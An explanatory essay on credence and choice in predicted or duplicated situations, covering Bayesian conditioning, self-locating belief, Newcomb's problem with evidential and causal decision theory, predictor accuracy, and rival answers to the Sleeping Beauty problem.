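# The probability of being in a simulated or predicted situation, and how it should affect choice

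## Credence, prediction and choice: the ideas needed

Epistemologists and decision theorists study how an agent should reason in a situation that would be very rare if it were real, or that exists only because someone predicted or simulated the agent. In a simple case, ten million people enter a lottery with one winner. The organisers bring the winner to a room where she can press a button to collect $1,000,000. To train their staff, they also bring 1,000 randomly picked losers to identical rooms, where any loser who presses the button owes $2,000. Ann entered the lottery, knows all of this, and is now in one of the rooms. Should she believe that she has won, and should she press the button?

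Ordinary probability theory is enough to answer both questions for Ann. It is less clear that it is enough when the world may contain several copies of the agent, or when someone has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the situation based on that prediction.

### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. The first, Probabilism, applies to any list of possibilities of which exactly one must hold: the credences in them may not be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum over the possibilities in which it is true. One well-known argument for the norm appeals to betting. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100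 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. She has then spent $105 to collect $100, whatever happens. (Critics answer that this gives only a practical reason to avoid such credences, and some Bayesians argue from accuracy instead.)

The second norm, Conditionalization, covers how an agent should change her credences when she learns evidence E. She should set her credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If she was twice as confident in one remaining possibility as in another before learning E, she still is afterwards.

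In symbols, the probability of a hypothesis H given E is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). Bayes' theorem follows from this definition, and its most convenient form here uses odds, where the odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that H is false:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

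Ann's prior odds of having won are 1 to 9,999,999. If she won, she was certain to end up in a room. If she lost, the chance was 1,000 in 9,999,999, or about one in ten thousand. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10,000, and her new odds are 1 to 1,000. Finding herself in the room is strong evidence that she won, but she should still be almost sure that she did not. Counting people gives the same odds, since 1,001 people are in such rooms and one of them is the winner.

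To decide whether to press the button, Ann needs to calculate the expected utility of pressing, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. If she values money in proportion to its amount, pressing is worth (1/1,001) × $1,000,000 − (1,000/1,001) × $2,000, or about −$999, so she should not press. If the organisers had brought in only 100 losers, her credence in having won would be 1/101, still under 1%, but pressing would be worth about $7,900. Ann should then press even though she believes she has almost certainly lost, because an improbable hypothesis can determine the best choice when the stakes are high enough.

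### Self-locating belief

Ann does not know who won the draw, which is a fact about the world. Someone who knows every such fact can still be uncertain which person he is. Suppose two rooms, one in Oslo and one in Lima, look identical from inside. Each has one occupant, and both occupants are named Ben and have the same memories. Each Ben has a complete and accurate description of the world, including the contents of both rooms. He knows what the man in each room is doing, but he does not know which of them he is.

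Ben lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is rather than about what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) traces the modern discussion largely to papers that David Lewis and John Perry published in 1979. Lewis imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Each would learn something by finding out, so Lewis concluded that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions about the world. The gods' situation is often compared to having a map that is complete except for the "you are here" arrow.

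Perry's example has more to do with action. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe that he himself was making a mess. Some philosophers deny that such beliefs form a category of their own, but the example strongly suggests that they affect what people do.

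The rules of probability can cover these beliefs if credence is spread over the positions that the agent might occupy in each possible world, instead of over whole worlds. Ben gives credence 1 to his world and has to divide it between Oslo and Lima. An even split looks natural, but it needs an argument. Cases are harder when the agent is unsure about both the world and its own position in it. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the world would contain one Ben or two, and a Ben who wakes in such a room considers how the coin landed. The room is there on either result, so the zeroing step of Conditionalization removes neither world, and philosophers disagree over whether the world with two Bens should gain credence. Elga (2000) posed a question of this form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, about a sleeper whom researchers wake once or twice.

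### Newcomb's problem

Some situations, unlike the lottery with Ann, depend on what someone expects the agent to do. A predictor is someone who forecasts an agent's choice and arranges the agent's situation accordingly. In the standard example, a predictor has set out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing and left it empty if he forecast two-boxing. He has already done this by the time the agent chooses.

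| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", with introducing it to philosophers. Later writers have tightened the conditions. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, assumes that the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, cares only about the money from this one episode, and values it in proportion to its amount. He also assumes that the predictor is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take two.

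Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that gives the highest expected value when the agent conditions on doing it. For an act A and possible states S₁, S₂ and so on, the quantity to maximise is

Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × utility(A and Sᵢ)

Conditional on one-boxing, the agent has credence R that the opaque box is full, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × R. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 × R + $1,001,000 × (1 − R). If R = 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT favours one-boxing. The two values are equal at R = 0.5005, so EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

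Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Philosophers have formulated the theory in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. In Lewis's version the agent lists hypotheses K₁, K₂ and so on about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and weights outcomes by its unconditional credence in each:

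Σ P(Kᵢ) × utility(A and Kᵢ)

In Newcomb's problem, the two such hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. If the agent's credence that the box is full is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. It is also the dominant act, meaning that it does better under both hypotheses.

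The dispute is over which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's response to readers' letters, many of which objected that dominance reasoning applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The contents of the box are not independent of the choice. The states "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly" are, but if we use those, neither act dominates the other. Nozick had considered this restriction in his original essay and rejected it because of a case about inheritance. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son mildly prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but deciding to become an academic would be evidence that he has the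 gene. Nozick thought it absurd to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father was.

One weakness of the case is that the son already knows which career he prefers, and this preference may be as good a sign of the gene as the choice would be. If it is, the choice gives him no further evidence that he has the gene, and a follower of EDT can become an academic too. Nozick himself warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by pointing to an easy one that resembles it. Anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case is less clear.

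One-boxers argue more simply that people who take one box leave with more money. Causal decision theorists grant this, but reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people, and that any given one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They hold to this even when the predictor is certain to be right. Neal observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 letters to the magazine favoured one box and 37 favoured both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

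### Policies, before and after

So far the agent has been choosing an act. It could also choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation it might face, or for how probable to make each act. One can judge a policy ex ante, meaning from the standpoint of the agent before it learns which situation it is in. One can then compare the result with the updated choice, which is the act that looks best after the agent has conditioned on everything it now knows, including its situation.

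For Ann the timing makes no difference. Before the draw, the policy of pressing the button if she reaches a room is worth (1/10,000,000) × $1,000,000 − (1,000/10,000,000) × $2,000, or minus ten cents. This is the earlier figure of −$999 multiplied by her chance of reaching a room, which is 1,001 in ten million. That chance does not depend on her policy, because the organisers did not pick people for the rooms by guessing who would press. Since it is also positive, multiplying by it cannot change which policy is best.

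Newcomb's predictor does act on a guess of that kind. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a version in which he fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if the agent two-boxes. Let the agent's policy be to one-box with probability p, and suppose that the chance of a full box rises in a straight line with p, from 0.25 to 0.75. (Nozick's own predictor punishes randomisers by leaving the box empty.) Ex ante, the policy is worth

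$1,000,000 × (0.25 + 0.5p) + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $251,000 + $499,000 × p

The best policy is p = 1, always one-boxing, which has an expected value of $750,000, against $251,000 for always two-boxing. By the moment of choice, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and a causal decision theorist has some credence q that it is full. The expected value of p is then $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This falls by $1,000 as p goes from 0 to 1, so the best choice is now p = 0, always two-boxing.

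The causal decision theorist reverses her judgment because her policy could influence the prediction when she assessed it beforehand, but her act can no longer do so afterwards. Her preferences about money are the same, and she has learned nothing about what is in the box. Her second calculation assumes that she is facing the real boxes and is not part of a simulation run by the predictor, which some writers reject. A follower of EDT does not reverse her judgment in this problem, because she weights the outcomes by the same conditional probabilities on both occasions and takes one box each time. When the two standpoints conflict, the act that the best ex ante policy requires is called the updateless choice.

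Some defenders of CDT accept the conflict and explain it by distinguishing a disposition from an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory explains that an agent who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to develop a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will bring about a favourable prediction. On this view, it does not follow that one-boxing is rational once the agent is in front of the boxes. Several of Gardner's correspondents hoped to exploit this difference. If the predictor was going to examine them while they were still thinking, they would try to settle on one box, then change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit.

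At least for a causal decision theorist, "ex ante" must also specify a time. If the predictor uses a DNA sample taken at the agent's birth, the agent cannot causally affect the prediction at any later time, so CDT favours a policy of two-boxing however early in life the agent considers the question. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating policies evidentially, by their expected value conditional on the agent's having them. By that standard, one-boxing is the best policy even for an agent who first hears of the boxes decades after the predictor took the sample.

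## What a predictor's accuracy does and does not tell you

Writers on Newcomb's problem usually give the predictor's accuracy as a single figure, such as 90% or 99%, which can stand for any of three quantities. Accuracy given the choice is the share of one-boxers whose choice he predicted correctly, together with the same share for two-boxers. Accuracy given the prediction is the share of his one-boxing predictions that were correct, together with the same share for his two-boxing predictions. Overall accuracy is the share of all his predictions that were correct.

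### Why the overall share is not enough

EDT needs accuracy given the choice, because it weights outcomes by their probabilities conditional on the act. Schmidtz and Wright write the predictor's accuracy in this form, as the probability that he predicted one box given that you took one. Call this R₁, and call the corresponding figure for two-boxers R₂. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × R₁ and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R₂), so EDT favours one-boxing when

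R₁ + R₂ > 1.001

If the two figures are equal, this gives the threshold of 0.5005 found earlier. A predictor who ignores the players and forecasts one-boxing for a random fraction f of them has R₁ = f and R₂ = 1 − f, which sum to 1. A sum only slightly above 1 is enough for EDT to favour one-boxing.

Levi (1978) objected in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, that the usual description of the problem does not give these figures. As Neal reports the argument, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the overall share of correct predictions is close to 1. That share does not determine accuracy given the choice or accuracy given the prediction, because both also depend on how many players choose each way. Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

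Suppose 10,000 people play, 1% of them one-box, and the predictor correctly predicts 99% of the one-boxers and 99% of the two-boxers.

| | Forecast one-boxing (box full) | Forecast two-boxing (box empty) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Takes both boxes | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

His overall accuracy is also 99%, but half of the 198 people who find a full box are two-boxers. Two-boxers are so common that he mistakenly fills as many boxes for them as he correctly fills for one-boxers. The prior odds that a player is a one-boxer are 1 to 99, and a full box is 99 times as likely for a one-boxer as for a two-boxer, so by Bayes' theorem the odds after seeing a full box are even. EDT still favours one-boxing, since 99% of one-boxers get the million and only 1% of two-boxers do. The even odds matter to someone who has learned the forecast and wants to know how the player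 will choose.

A predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody would also be 99% accurate overall, since he would be right about all 9,900 two-boxers and wrong about all 100 one-boxers. But he would never fill a box, so one-boxers would get nothing and two-boxers would get $1,000. EDT therefore favours two-boxing with this predictor, the opposite of its advice for the first one. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's recollection that he first saw no puzzle in a 90% success rate, because he was sure almost everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could safely say so each time. Stalnaker added that he had been wrong about what people choose.

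A skilled predictor can even have a lower overall accuracy than an unskilled one. In an example of Neal's, 15% of people one-box. The predictor can tell whether a player belongs to a large group, with four-fifths of the population, in which 5% one-box, or a small group in which 55% do. If he forecasts the more common choice in the player's group, he is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers, or 87% of players overall. Always forecasting two-boxing would be right 85% of the time. Neal prefers the accuracy to be equal for one-boxers and two-boxers, which the predictor can arrange by randomising. The highest accuracy he can reach for both is 77%, by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and 13.9% of the large one. He then makes more mistakes than if he always forecast two-boxing, and about 63% of the people who find a full box take both. Yet R₁ + R₂ is 1.54,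 well above what EDT requires for one-boxing, because his forecasts carry information about the choice.

How much Levi's objection matters therefore depends on the mix of players. If a share b of players one-box and the overall accuracy is A, the worst case for one-boxers is that all the errors fall on them, so R₁ is at least 1 − (1 − A)/b. Among the philosophers who picked a side in the 2020 survey, about 44% took one box. If players divided that way, an overall accuracy of 99% would guarantee an R₁ of at least 97.7% and an R₂ of at least 98.2%, and the objection would have little force. Other groups are more lopsided. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports a 2012 survey of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality where decision theory is a regular topic, in which 726 respondents chose one box and 78 chose both. If those people played as they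 answered, a predictor who forecast one-boxing for all of them would be right 90% of the time, the accuracy several philosophers stipulate for a "reliable" predictor. The opaque box would always be full, and EDT would favour taking both boxes.

Neal answers Levi by requiring that the predictor's accuracy be stated separately for each choice, since this measures its skill whatever the mix of players. This seems right as a way to state the problem, but a player who knows only the overall record still lacks the figures she needs. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky avoided this difficulty in an experiment that Neal describes. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices, that 92% of earlier participants who took only the opaque box had found the prize in it, and that only 17% of those who took both had. In the notation above, R₁ was 0.92 and R₂ was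 0.83. Of these participants, 65% took only the opaque box.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the arguments for one box and for both boxes in Newcomb's problem assume different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probability of each variable depends on the others. As Neal summarises them, one net specifies the predictor's accuracy given the choice, and the other makes the prediction and the choice probabilistically independent. Neal replies that the second net removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A causal decision theorist does not need that net, because she uses her unconditional credence that the box is full, even if her choice is strong evidence about it. If Neal is right, agreeing on every detail of the predictor's accuracy will not settle whether to take one box.

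### Whose error rate is it?

A 1% error rate might be the share of past games the predictor got wrong, an estimate of how often he would be wrong about further people drawn in the same way, or an upper limit on his chance of error with each individual. Only the upper limit applies to every player, whatever her characteristics. A track record alone cannot establish that limit, because a predictor who is right about 99% of all players might be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of them.

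Neal therefore separates the probability that an outside observer would assign, based on past frequencies, from the player's own. He attributes a similar distinction to Ellery Eells, who contrasted beliefs about a randomly selected participant with beliefs about the particular person deciding. For the problem to be valid, Neal requires that nothing a player knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. If C is the event that the prediction is correct, A is either act, and B is everything she knows that could bear on the matter, then

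P(C | A and B) = R

for both acts. B includes her memories, her opinion of her decision theory course, and how her deliberation is going. Neal allows small departures from R, since no real case would fit exactly. He also requires that the population include people who would choose each way. If all the players were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, and the predictor's task would be trivial.

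The condition fails if the player can work out the forecast for herself. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which a predictor named Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes. Before choosing, she can infer that her box is empty, so taking one box would give her no reason to expect a million. The 99% figure is accurate, but it no longer describes this contestant's evidence. Neal then changes the story so that the contestant has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and does not know what her fellow students think. The condition can still fail, because she may believe that people with her background are too rare to have affected Cassandra's record.

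It also fails if players can randomise in a way the predictor cannot foresee. Suppose that half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell which half a player belongs to. If he forecasts each player's more likely choice, his forecasts are correct for 80% of the players who take one box and 80% of those who take both. But a player who has settled on 0.8 knows that the predictor must have forecast one-boxing, so the prediction is certain to be correct if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

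Private knowledge is the most common reason a predictor's record might not apply to a player. She may think of an argument for two-boxing that seems new to her and doubt that the predictor allowed for it. Neal thinks such doubts are harder to sustain when the predictor is highly accurate. If he is right about 90% of people, a player can easily believe that she has some trait, shared by fewer than one in ten, that makes his record irrelevant to her. If he is right about 99.99%, she has to believe that she belongs to a special 0.01%, which is much harder. Nozick thought near-certainty was crucial for a different reason. He believed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts this and expects that many people would still take one box.

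Neal also calculates how much private knowledge should matter. In one example, a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7 sorts people into two equal groups, and each player also knows whether she has a trait that he does not track. Before learning his accuracy, she regards every rate of one-boxing as equally likely for each combination of group and trait. If half of all players have the trait, her credence that he is right about her stays at 0.7, because nothing distinguishes players with the trait from those without it. If only a fifth have it and she is one of them, her credence drops to about 0.56, while players without it should have a credence of about 0.73. The predictor's success must come mostly from the larger set of people, so his record is weaker evidence about the smaller one.

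These departures are too small to change EDT's advice. A credence of 0.56 for each act gives a sum of about 1.12, still above 1.001. In the most extreme case Neal tabulates, a player knows she belongs to the smaller of two groups and initially expects most people in both to take two boxes. Her credence that the prediction is correct is about 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.29 if she takes both. The sum is 1.06, so EDT still favours one-boxing. EDT would favour two-boxing only if a player's private knowledge removed almost all the evidence her choice gives about the box, as it does for Cassandra's philosophy student.

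### Doubting the stated rate

The player can doubt the predictor's stated accuracy as well as whether it applies to her. If she believes a predictor is right 90% of the time, a one-in-a-billion chance that the true figure is 50% barely changes her expectations. The same doubt matters much more when the stated error rate is tiny, such as the 10⁻²⁴ (one in a trillion trillion) in the Bomb case, where the agent reads the forecast before choosing.

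Suppose that an agent is told that the error rate is 10⁻²⁴. She gives one chance in 10⁹ to the hypothesis that the true rate is 1 in 100, and the rest of her credence to the stated rate. Her probability that the next prediction is wrong is then

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² + (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹¹

This is ten trillion times the stated rate, and nearly all of it comes from her doubt. If someone offers her $100 to insure the next prediction against error, the stated rate implies that she would break even if she agreed to pay out $10²⁶ for an error. Once she allows for her doubt, the break-even payout is only $10¹³. Both figures assume that she values money in proportion to its amount.

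Now suppose that she observes an error. The odds in favour of the stated rate become

(10⁹ / 1) × (10⁻²⁴ / 10⁻²) = 10⁻¹³

The agent was almost certain of the stated rate before she saw the mistake, but the probability that it is correct is now about one in ten trillion. She should conclude that the predictor is the ordinary kind, which errs once in a hundred predictions, and expect further errors at that rate. An agent who still treats the predictor as nearly infallible after seeing a mistake has not updated on that evidence.

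More evidence beforehand could reduce the doubt. For the stated rate to account for most of her expected error, her credence in the 1-in-100 hypothesis would have to fall below 10⁻²². About 3,000 consecutive correct predictions would be enough, because a predictor who errs once in a hundred times has less than one chance in 10¹³ of such a run. But those 3,000 successes would hardly count against a true rate of one in a million. Testing a rate of 10⁻²⁴ directly would take on the order of 10²⁴ predictions, or about four million years with eight billion people each playing once a second.

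Even after that many trials, she could still doubt whether they had included people like her or whether the record was true. Shafir and Tversky's program did not exist, and they made up the accuracy they announced, although their participants apparently believed it. Neal's plan for staging a realistic Newcomb problem also starts with deception. To find out how people choose, the organisers must first convince them that a predictor is already accurate, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past players. Someone who knew this would have good reason to distrust testimony about the predictor's record.

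A thought experiment can exclude all this by stipulation. In Neal's cases, the players have strong enough evidence about the setup, including the value of R, that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. A good argument for allowing such stipulations is that a decision theory takes credences and values and gives advice, so we can ask what it advises for any coherent set of them, however strange. If the agent has credence 1 that the error rate is 10⁻²⁴, conditioning on an error leaves that credence at 1, and she regards what she saw as an extraordinary accident. The objection that a real agent would suspect fraud applies to a different case, in which her initial credence is below 1.

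But the stipulation excludes much more when the error rate is extremely low. For a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7, ignoring a one-in-a-billion doubt is harmless, and well within the small departures from R that Neal permits. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, the same doubt accounts for almost all of the chance of error, and ignoring it reduces that chance by a factor of ten trillion. Neal declines to consider a predictor who is certain to be right, partly because he cannot see how a player could be absolutely certain of it. It seems similarly doubtful that anyone could be certain that a rate is 10⁻²⁴ and not 10⁻¹¹.

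The stipulation is enough to work out what a theory advises, but it can cause trouble when an author argues that the advice is wrong. The author usually appeals to the reader's sense of what the agent should do, and readers have no practice in being certain of a rate like 10⁻²⁴. A reader who learns that such a predictor has just made a mistake may well stop trusting him, as she should without the stipulation, by the calculation above. If she then finds a theory's advice absurd, she may be reacting to a chance of error that she was supposed to ignore.

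## Rules for updating on your own situation

In all these calculations, the player knew who and where she was and was uncertain only about the predictor. If the world might contain several people with exactly her evidence, she also needs a rule for how the number of such people should affect her credences about the world. Philosophers have tested the candidate rules mainly on the Sleeping Beauty problem.

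On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be?

### A third or a half

Elga argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. When she wakes, she may be in any of three positions: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two wakings feel the same from inside. The two tails positions therefore deserve equal credence, though this step uses a principle of indifference that has its critics. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should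 be 1/2. The researchers need the coin only to decide what to do on Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday evening, and Elga held that the timing should not affect her credence. She would then be considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. The two Monday positions are therefore equally likely as well, so each of the three gets 1/3.

In Elga's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, even though she was certain on Sunday that she would wake. Elga accepted that waking rules out no possible world for her. He explained the drop by her position in time, which was irrelevant to the coin on Sunday but becomes relevant when she wakes. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that today is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is a weighted average of the two.

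David Lewis defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply. He argued that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, and that Beauty gets none because she already knew she would wake. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, and she gives 1/4 to each tails position. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails positions, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Lewis accepted this result even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. He wrote that hearing it is Monday gives her evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it".

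Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, uses that explanation to challenge Lewis's first step. If learning that you are not in the future can be evidence about a coin, then learning as you wake that you are in the experiment, and that it is no longer Sunday evening, might be evidence too. Lewis gave no reason to count only the first. Bostrom also uses a more extreme case to show how strange the Monday credence can become. Beauty wakes, learns that it is Monday, and hears that a fair coin is about to be tossed ten times. If it lands heads every time, the experiment ends. Otherwise the researchers will wake her on a million days in all, erasing her memory each time. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, but Lewis's reasoning gives her a credence of about 99.8% in that outcome. With that credence, she should accept a bet that pays $1,000 for ten heads and costs her $100,000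 otherwise.

Halfers have answered by attacking Elga's second step. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, follows Marc Burock's objection that if Beauty knows the coin will be tossed on Monday evening, learning that it is Monday gives her information she would not have if the coin had been tossed on Sunday. Zhang calculates that if the researchers toss the coin on Sunday evening, Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. But the calculation assumes the halfer's answer by starting with a credence of 1/2 in heads-and-Monday. It therefore shows that the halfer's numbers are consistent, without refuting Elga's argument. Lewis, though a halfer, agreed with Elga that the time of the toss makes no difference.

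The best arguments that I know of in this literature for answering 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem would be poor if they depended on amnesia. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) removes the amnesia.

A sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants a child by him. He tosses a coin. On tails he will have a child with both women, and on heads only with the one whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has not read. You are his child, you know all this, and you have never seen the book. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. Your mother, reasoning from the same facts, will agree. If you later learn that your city comes first, your credence should return to 1/2, because you would have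 been born either way. Elga says Beauty's credence should also be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday.

Neal also adds a Prince to the experiment. The researchers wake him in Beauty's room on both days, however the coin lands, and erase his memory in between. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should have credence 1/3 in heads, because she was half as likely to be awake on heads as on tails. He and Beauty can discuss everything they know, but a halfer must hold that she should agree that his reasoning is right for him and still keep her own credence at 1/2.

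### Two questions about one sleeper

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. One question is how strongly Beauty's present evidence supports heads. Her knowledge of the setup equally supports four combinations of coin result (heads or tails) and day (Monday or Tuesday). Because she is awake, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. Heads is true in one of the remaining three, and Schwarz accepts this argument for 1/3.

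The other question is how she should plan on Sunday to revise her beliefs, given that she may lose a day's memories. Schwarz judges a plan by how accurate she can expect the resulting beliefs to be. Let x be the credence in heads with which she will wake, and measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth. A heads waking then costs (1 − x)² and each tails waking costs x². If the two tails wakings are averaged, the expected cost is

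½(1 − x)² + ½x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2. If they are added together, it is

½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²)

which is lowest at x = 1/3. The best plan therefore depends on whether to average or add.

Schwarz argues for averaging successors' accuracy scores rather than adding them. Adding would make people steadily more confident, without any supporting observation, in any theory on which they keep splitting into several successors, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If accuracy scores are positive, adding would also imply that it is better, as far as knowledge goes, to split into many badly mistaken people than to remain one well-informed person. With averaging, the best plan leads Beauty to 1/2, while her evidence on waking supports 1/3. Schwarz sides with the plan because he rejects the view that rational belief depends only on present evidence.

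Schwarz's diagnosis explains why each answer can look obvious, but the argument for 1/2 depends on the averaging being sound. He admits that averaging over a whole future gives absurd results. For example, someone with an even chance of dying soon after she wakes would have to wake up confident that she is about to die. He therefore averages only over a person's immediate successors, and has no general rule.

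### The rules as formulas

Let P(W) be your prior credence in a hypothesis W about the world. Let n(W) be the number of people with exactly your evidence if W is true, counting each waking of one person separately. Let R(W) be the number of people in the reference class, the group from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. Each rule gives every hypothesis a weight, and your credence in W is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

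- Thirding: P(W) × n(W)
- Halfing: P(W) if n(W) is at least 1, and otherwise 0
- Self-sampling: P(W) × n(W) / R(W)
- Full non-indexical conditioning: P(W) × P(someone has exactly your memories | W)

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) associates self-sampling with the halfer's answer, but self-sampling gives that answer only when the reference class is narrow. If Beauty's class contains just her own wakings in the experiment, n(W) and R(W) are equal and her credence in heads is 1/2. Neal shows that her credence falls as the class grows. If the class also includes the Prince's wakings, hers are one of three on heads and two of four on tails, so her credence in heads is (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/4), or 2/5. If it includes every human waking, one more hardly changes R(W), and her credence is very close to 1/3.

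Halfers also disagree about Beauty's credence in heads after she learns that it is Monday, because they use different reference classes. Lewis keeps all of her wakings in the class and gets 2/3. Bostrom applies the halfing rule afresh to her new situation, which occurs once whether the coin lands heads or tails, and gets 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. He argues that this breaks no rule of conditioning, because the Beauty who knows the day occupies a different position from the Beauty who did not. One odd result of his model is that if the researchers run the experiment in two separate weeks and Beauty cannot tell which week it is, her credence that this week's coin landed heads falls to 5/12. With many repetitions, it approaches 1/3.

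| Rule | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfing, Lewis's version | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Halfing, Bostrom's version | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling, wakings of Beauty and the Prince | 2/5 | 4/7 |
| Self-sampling, all human wakings | about 1/3 | about 1/2 |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neal found that the reference class drops out if self-sampling is combined with self-indication. He uses "self-indication" for one step only, which multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the number of people it puts in the reference class. Take two hypotheses, A and B, with equal priors. Under self-sampling alone, the credence in A is

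P(A | your evidence) = [½ × n(A)/R(A)] / [½ × n(A)/R(A) + ½ × n(B)/R(B)]

and a different class gives different values of R and usually a different answer. Self-indication replaces the prior of ½ for each hypothesis with a weight of ½ × R(A) or ½ × R(B):

P(A | your evidence) = [½ × R(A) × n(A)/R(A)] / [½ × R(A) × n(A)/R(A) + ½ × R(B) × n(B)/R(B)]

Every R cancels, which leaves n(A) / [n(A) + n(B)], the thirding rule. This result holds for any reference class that includes everyone who could have had your evidence.

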